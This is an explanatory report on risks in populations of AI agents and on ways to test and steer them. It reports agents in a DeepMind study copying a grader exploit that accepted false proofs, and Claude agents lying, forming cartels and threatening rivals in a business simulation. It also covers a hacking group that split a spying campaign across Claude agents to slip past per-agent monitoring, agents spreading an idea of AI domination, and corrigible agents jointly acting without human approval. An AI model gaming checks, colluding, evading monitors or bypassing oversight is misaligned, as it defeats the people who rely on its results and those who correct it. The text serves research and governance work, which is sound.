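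On 3 September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They gave the agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. From the start, the agents had open channels to one another: a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for all the agents to study.

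The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit, but only the grader enforced this rule. The first agent to submit an accepted proof for a problem closed it to all the others.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that the grader accepted proofs that redefined the symbols in a conjecture to make it trivially true. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

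Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five more refused at first but later joined in. Another 24 refused and objected, and the other 62 never noticed it. Most agents did nothing wrong, but nearly half of the group's results were worthless.

The five converts had seen false proofs pass without punishment, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was "a bluff". They were also competing with other agents, so one that spent an hour on an honest proof could lose the problem to one that cheated in seconds. This became more likely as cheating spread. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue faced a similar choice.

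The objectors tried several ways to stop the cheating. One audited the library, told three peers privately that the proofs were fake, and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed that the trick worked but did not use it, then posted a public warning, filed a bug report and left. A third demanded that the organisers remove the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Clark reports that several agents, including some that had cheated, also proposed fixes to the grader.

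None of this worked, because the agents could not challenge a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Their complaints went to a feedback line that nobody read during the run. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour also appeared in independent runs.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the grader would not be enough, because agents would keep finding new flaws. They propose treating the library as a shared resource, like the fisheries and pastures that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Users of such resources can often manage them with rules they help to make. Agents would have ways to settle disputes, and penalties would start small and increase for repeated violations. According to The Indian Express, the researchers also argue that agents denied legitimate channels turn to hidden ones. They recommend "attractive, structured,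 auditable, and monitored communication channels".

### Open channels and closed ones

In the DeepMind run, 24 of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating objected to it. On OpenAI's board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack. It is tempting to credit the open channels, which let honest agents see the false proofs and warn others. But the two cases differ in many other ways:

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
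|---|---|---|
| Task | Breaking into test software | Proving conjectures |
| Channel | Improvised by the agents | Provided by the researchers |
| Agents on it | Those that found it, usually while trying to cheat | All 100, from the start |
| Effect of other agents' cheating | Useful discoveries | Fewer problems left to solve |
| Time covered | About five days | About an hour and a half |

Any of these could explain the difference, as could the models and their training. DeepMind's channels reached every agent, including those least inclined to cheat, while OpenAI's board may have reached few such agents. Cheating also harmed the other DeepMind agents, because each false proof took a problem away from them. On OpenAI's board, it harmed a company that had no agent there to object, much like the buyers in the pricing experiments.

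Neither case tested the monitored channel that Paglieri and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's staff were not following the board during the attack, and DeepMind's agents sent complaints to a line that nobody was reading. A proper comparison would give the same model the same tasks with no channel, with an open channel, and with one that staff read and act on.

For now, the two companies emphasise different remedies. OpenAI is building more isolated virtual computers, restricting internet access and spending more on monitoring its models' reasoning. It doesn't object to agents communicating and still trains them to work in teams. The quick return of the message board at OpenAI supports DeepMind's point that agents will look for another channel when they lose one. However, the board depended on a shared store that OpenAI had left open, so its return doesn't show that stricter isolation would fail.

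Vaid's results suggest why the warnings in the DeepMind run had so little effect. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record showed a teammate's cheat without a label, compared with 82 per cent if the record marked it as accepted. DeepMind's grader had accepted every false proof before anyone could object. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. The second measure would probably not be enough by itself. In one experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

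## Testing and steering populations of AI agents

Hidden tests and reversible acceptances would change the rules of a group without changing any agent in it. The usual argument for working at this level is that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents", as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) put it in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. This is logically true, as the ten chargers with their individual limits prove. But it doesn't establish how often safe agents form an unsafe group, or which kinds of safety carry over from the agents to the group.

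Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed possible causes in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They described three ways for a group to fail: agents with a common goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. They also named seven risk factors:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't.
- Network effects: the links between agents let errors and changes spread.
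- Selection pressures: training or competition favours harmful behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents' reactions to one another make the system swing or run away.
- Commitment problems: agents can't make promises that others can trust.
- Emergent agency: the group acquires goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: having several agents creates new openings for attack.

A real attack used this last type of opening. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude divide a spying campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave the tasks to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign in time. The hackers chose this outcome, unlike drivers in a traffic jam, but the attack shows that a safeguard that examines one agent at a time can miss what the agents are doing together.

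### When agents that accept correction resist it together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. It builds on a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which an agent is unsure how much an action is worth to people. The agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or forbid the action, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The agent has a reason to wait because the person knows the action's true value and will probably block it if it is harmful. But people make mistakes, so a sufficiently confident agent does better by acting at once.

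Suppose the agent's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent prefers to wait for the person's decision when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the person is. At β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time. If σ is also 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would be worth alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. The table gives the first agent's expected payoffs.

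| First agent | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Waits | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switches off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers to wait, so it is corrigible on its own. If the second agent launches, the first expects a loss whatever it does, and the loss is smallest if it launches too. Waiting would risk the manager choosing to run only the second campaign. The second agent is in a similar position, and the only stable pair of choices is for both to launch without asking. The agents and the manager all receive the same payoff, so the agents share the same interests and differ only in their forecasts.

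Agrawal and colleagues also proved that any number of individually corrigible agents form a corrigible group if the values of their actions add up (u₁ + u₂ for two agents), because one agent's reason to wait then doesn't depend on what the others do. Small departures from addition can break this guarantee. For example, an agent that expects its action to add 0.4 will wait, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. But if the two agents' actions together bring a bonus of 0.15, the agent expects to add 0.55 once the other has acted, so it acts too.

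The result depends on the manager making mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always chose the best option. In the advertising example, it also depends on the agents disagreeing, because an agent that rated both campaigns equally would not launch in response to the other's launch. But the agents could be less confident than they are in this example. By the paper's formula, launching together is stable whenever each agent expects its own campaign to gain more than 0.3 and the other campaign to lose the same amount.

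The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate and can override the manager. If the software blocked any launch the manager hadn't approved, the agents would have no choice to make. Agrawal and colleagues call failure "the norm" when values don't simply add up, but they left most of the supporting plots for an extended version.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave a simpler example that falls outside their formal model. Two nations' AI systems detect a cyber threat. If both wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. Acting has the higher expected payoff only if the other system is more than two-thirds likely to act, so nations that could verify each other's restraint could keep the better outcome.

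### Assigning responsibility for a joint result

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that once AI agents are autonomous enough, nobody can legitimately divide responsibility for some outcomes among individuals. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents react to one another. They consider a division legitimate only if it meets four conditions: everyone held responsible affected the outcome, no one's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, at least one share is more than trivial, and the shares add up to 1.

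In a loop of one doctor and two AI systems, Λ is the autonomy of the less autonomous system on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, and nobody can bear a larger share of the responsibility than that. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three can bear at most 0.3, for a total of 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. In a loop with n members, the shares can add up to 1 only if Λ is at most 1 − 1/n, the limit that gives the paper its title.

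The calculations are correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. The theorem applies only to outcomes that, by definition, nobody outside the loop can affect, which excludes two obvious candidates for responsibility: the company that built the systems and the hospital that could turn them off. The limit on foresight also leaves out how common an outcome is, even though the paper's appendix includes a term for this. If the loop causes delays on nine days out of ten, anyone can foresee a delay with a probability of 0.9, however autonomous the systems are. Courts also don't always need shares of responsibility that add up to 1, because under joint and several liability each defendant can be liable for the whole harm.

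Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their impossibility theorem no longer holds if responsibility can be collective. The impossibility also doesn't arise in any of their three worked examples, a hospital, a trading system and a government office. Their simulations of randomly generated groups only check that the model is internally consistent. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that people can't govern populations of agents, but it is a reason to agree in advance on who answers for a joint result.

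### The case for fixing individual agents

Even if safe agents can form an unsafe group, better agents may still be the best remedy. In Spain, some relays had the wrong settings, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards on the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Newer models also coordinate better, as Anthropic found when almost all of its Mythos 5 groups ended their conflicts with a truce.

Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to training Claude in business and in resisting hostile agents. When it left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Changing one model was enough to prevent cartels in this simulation, even though a cartel takes several agents.

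Harmful ideas may also be easier to contain than the OpenAI incident suggests. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread an idea. Beforehand, they had another model repeatedly rewrite the instructions, and kept the versions that spread the idea best. After 30 turns, they counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea.

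Enthusiasm for protecting whales spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running Gemini 3 Flash. The idea that AI should dominate humans also spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or either of two other models, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas rarely spread far when the first agent could reach only one other. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread.

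Anderson suggests that these results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. On OpenAI's message board, agents shared methods that worked. A warning about strange ideas might not stop an agent from copying a useful method.

Telling agents to distrust their peers in general also makes them less receptive to good answers. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered a question alone, then was told that several other models had all given a different answer. When the others were wrong, the models abandoned a correct answer on 22.8 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 71 per cent of factual questions without options. Instructions that helped models resist wrong peers also made them reject right ones, because seeing only the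 two answers gave them no way to judge which was better. Giving agents more information may work better, and *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) proposes showing them the honest reasons behind their peers' choices.

An experiment could test the two views. Researchers would take a group that fails, test each agent alone, correct every fault they find, and run the group again. If the failure disappears, better agents were the remedy, and if it persists, the interaction needs to change. They would also run the same agents without contact to see how interacting affects the results. Anderson reports that Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model working alone.

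Whether better judgement in individual agents prevents a bad collective outcome probably depends on the mechanism. It can stop an agent from joining an attack or passing on a harmful idea, but it can't make a cable carry more power, and a pricing agent that serves its owner perfectly still has a reason to keep prices high.

### Testing a whole population

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a group by the joint record of all its agents' actions and messages. Testers would also change which agents take part and how they are connected, and introduce faults in single agents or in the channels between them. One proposed measure is the rate of unsafe actions across the group. That rate would be zero for the overloaded street, where no charger did anything unsafe. Testers therefore also need to measure an outcome for the whole group, such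 as total load, average price or queue length, against a limit set in advance.

Developers can simulate thousands of agents without endangering anyone. The number of agents matters because a group of 50 may reach agreement when a group of 1,000 can't, and human helpers who keep up with a small fleet may fall behind with a large one. A tester can run the simulation with several different numbers of agents and check whether the result is still changing at the largest.

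The number of runs also matters. Thirty runs with 100 agents each produce 3,000 records of individual agents but only 30 of the group. A group that fails one run in ten on average would still pass all 30 about 4 per cent of the time.

Agents will also interact with other developers' models, and a result for one mixture may not hold for another, just as the string stability of traffic depends on the share of controlled cars. Ten models can form 45 pairs and 120 trios, even before a tester varies their proportions. Nobody can test every mixture, so it makes sense to start with those most likely to occur and those that seem most likely to fail.

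Live tests can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out. Shapira et al. (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave six agents email accounts, permanent file storage and unrestricted use of a computer's command line. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses. The study found ten vulnerabilities and six safety behaviours. But six agents are too few to show how thousands would share a resource.

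Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, so that the possible harm grows gradually. An operator might release 10 agents, then 100, then 1,000, and stop if the load each agent places on shared equipment or staff starts to rise. But a system can look healthy at every stage and still be vulnerable to a metastable failure, so the operator should also cause a small disruption at each stage, such as a one-minute outage, and check that the population recovers.

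Developers had published few such tests by late August 2026. They report a new model's abilities and risks in a system card. Anderson found that the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other multi-agent test in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena. Claude's cartels appeared there when several agents competed, so such tests are useful even if the remedy is to change the individual model.

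### Ways to steer a population

The options for steering depend on who controls the agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) considers three situations: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. A single operator can use any of the methods in this table, but when there are many operators, the power to act is divided among them.

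| Method | One operator | Many operators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and prices | The operator sets them | Whoever runs the shared resource sets them |
| Identity and records | The operator assigns names and keeps logs | A platform can require them; on the open internet, owners have to agree on a register |
| Variety of models | The operator buys from several developers | A platform or regulator could measure or limit any one model's share |
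| Sanctions | The operator restricts or removes agents | A platform can exclude agents; courts and regulators can act against owners |
| Power to pause | The operator stops all its agents | A platform can stop activity on its own systems; each owner can stop only its own agents elsewhere |

Limits and prices tackle congestion directly. A nightly limit on each household could have protected the simulated energy reserve that agents drained. A price, such as a congestion charge, is more flexible because urgent work can go first, but it restrains only agents that take their owners' costs into account.

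Both methods require knowing who is using the resource. In a Sybil attack, one agent poses as many, so it can collect many quotas or write its own favourable reviews. The department lists several defences, including one basic credential per person, agent identities that show whom each agent acts for, and software that looks for clusters of false accounts. Records also help investigators after a failure, as the missing fault records in Spain showed. But attackers can manipulate a register too, and the department says that the infrastructure for identifying agents is not yet widely established.

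Running agents on different models is meant to prevent shared mistakes. The department describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it should hold 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed, and all of them began trying to recover it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Different models might have been less likely to share this error. The department also suggests fixed formats for messages between agents, an agent that keeps the others on task, and saved checkpoints from which to restart.

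Using a variety of models can also make smaller failures more frequent. Suppose an operator moves 100 agents from one model to five independent ones, with 20 agents on each, and each model makes a certain error in 1 per cent of situations. The chance that all 100 agents make the error together falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion, but the chance that at least 20 do so rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The change is worthwhile only if the operator can cope with 20 errors at once.

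*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes steering agents through rewards and sanctions while they work. A "governance graph" would specify who can do what, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review evidence. The aim is to make following the rules an agent's best option, whatever goals it acquired in training. The paper presents the theory, and a companion paper applies it to collusion in a simulated market.

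To deter cheating, sanctions must be large enough and fall on the agent that cheated. If cheating gains an agent 10 points and the group catches one cheat in four, the penalty has to be more than 40 points. Points must also influence the agent's choices, and an agent whose task is about to end may have little to lose. In the DeepMind study, agents that cheated faced no penalty, despite the warnings in their instructions.

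Agents may also blame the wrong agent. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which part of their system had caused a failure. When they voted separately, they usually identified the right part. When they read one another's assessments first, they added their peers' suspect to their own, and the group settled on the most visible part. In one system, sharing assessments turned a correct verdict into a wrong one in about half of the cases and never corrected a wrong one. A group that uses sanctions should therefore collect each agent's judgement before showing it the others'. Agents can still help correct one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which groups coped better with faulty members when agents challenged each other's work or an inspector reviewed their messages.

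The power to pause agents is useful when nobody yet understands what is going wrong. The department suggests circuit breakers that act on suspicious patterns across many agents, such as synchronised price changes. Like a trading halt, such a pause applies to every agent. This helps with the problem that Agrawal and colleagues describe, because no agent has to wait while others act. But the robotaxis showed that stopping can itself cause harm. Whoever pauses the agents needs to know what each one must finish before it stops, and should restart them gradually to avoid a surge.

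### Rules already in force

Some existing rules address how machines act together, but they cover particular industries. American trading halts and price bands apply regardless of which firms' programs caused a fall in prices. California's rules for driverless cars let the state limit fleet sizes. Competition law can also apply to the owners of pricing software, as the case against RealPage showed.

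Tibebu and Shemtaga doubt that the approach of the EU's AI Act, which places obligations on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems, will work for highly autonomous agents in feedback loops with people. The full version of *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) aims to identify gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close, but it makes no policy recommendations.

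Trading halts are practical because shares trade on a limited number of exchanges, which can all stop at once. Agents on the open internet have no equivalent of these exchanges, so a similar rule would have to apply to their owners, the companies that supply their models, or the services they use.
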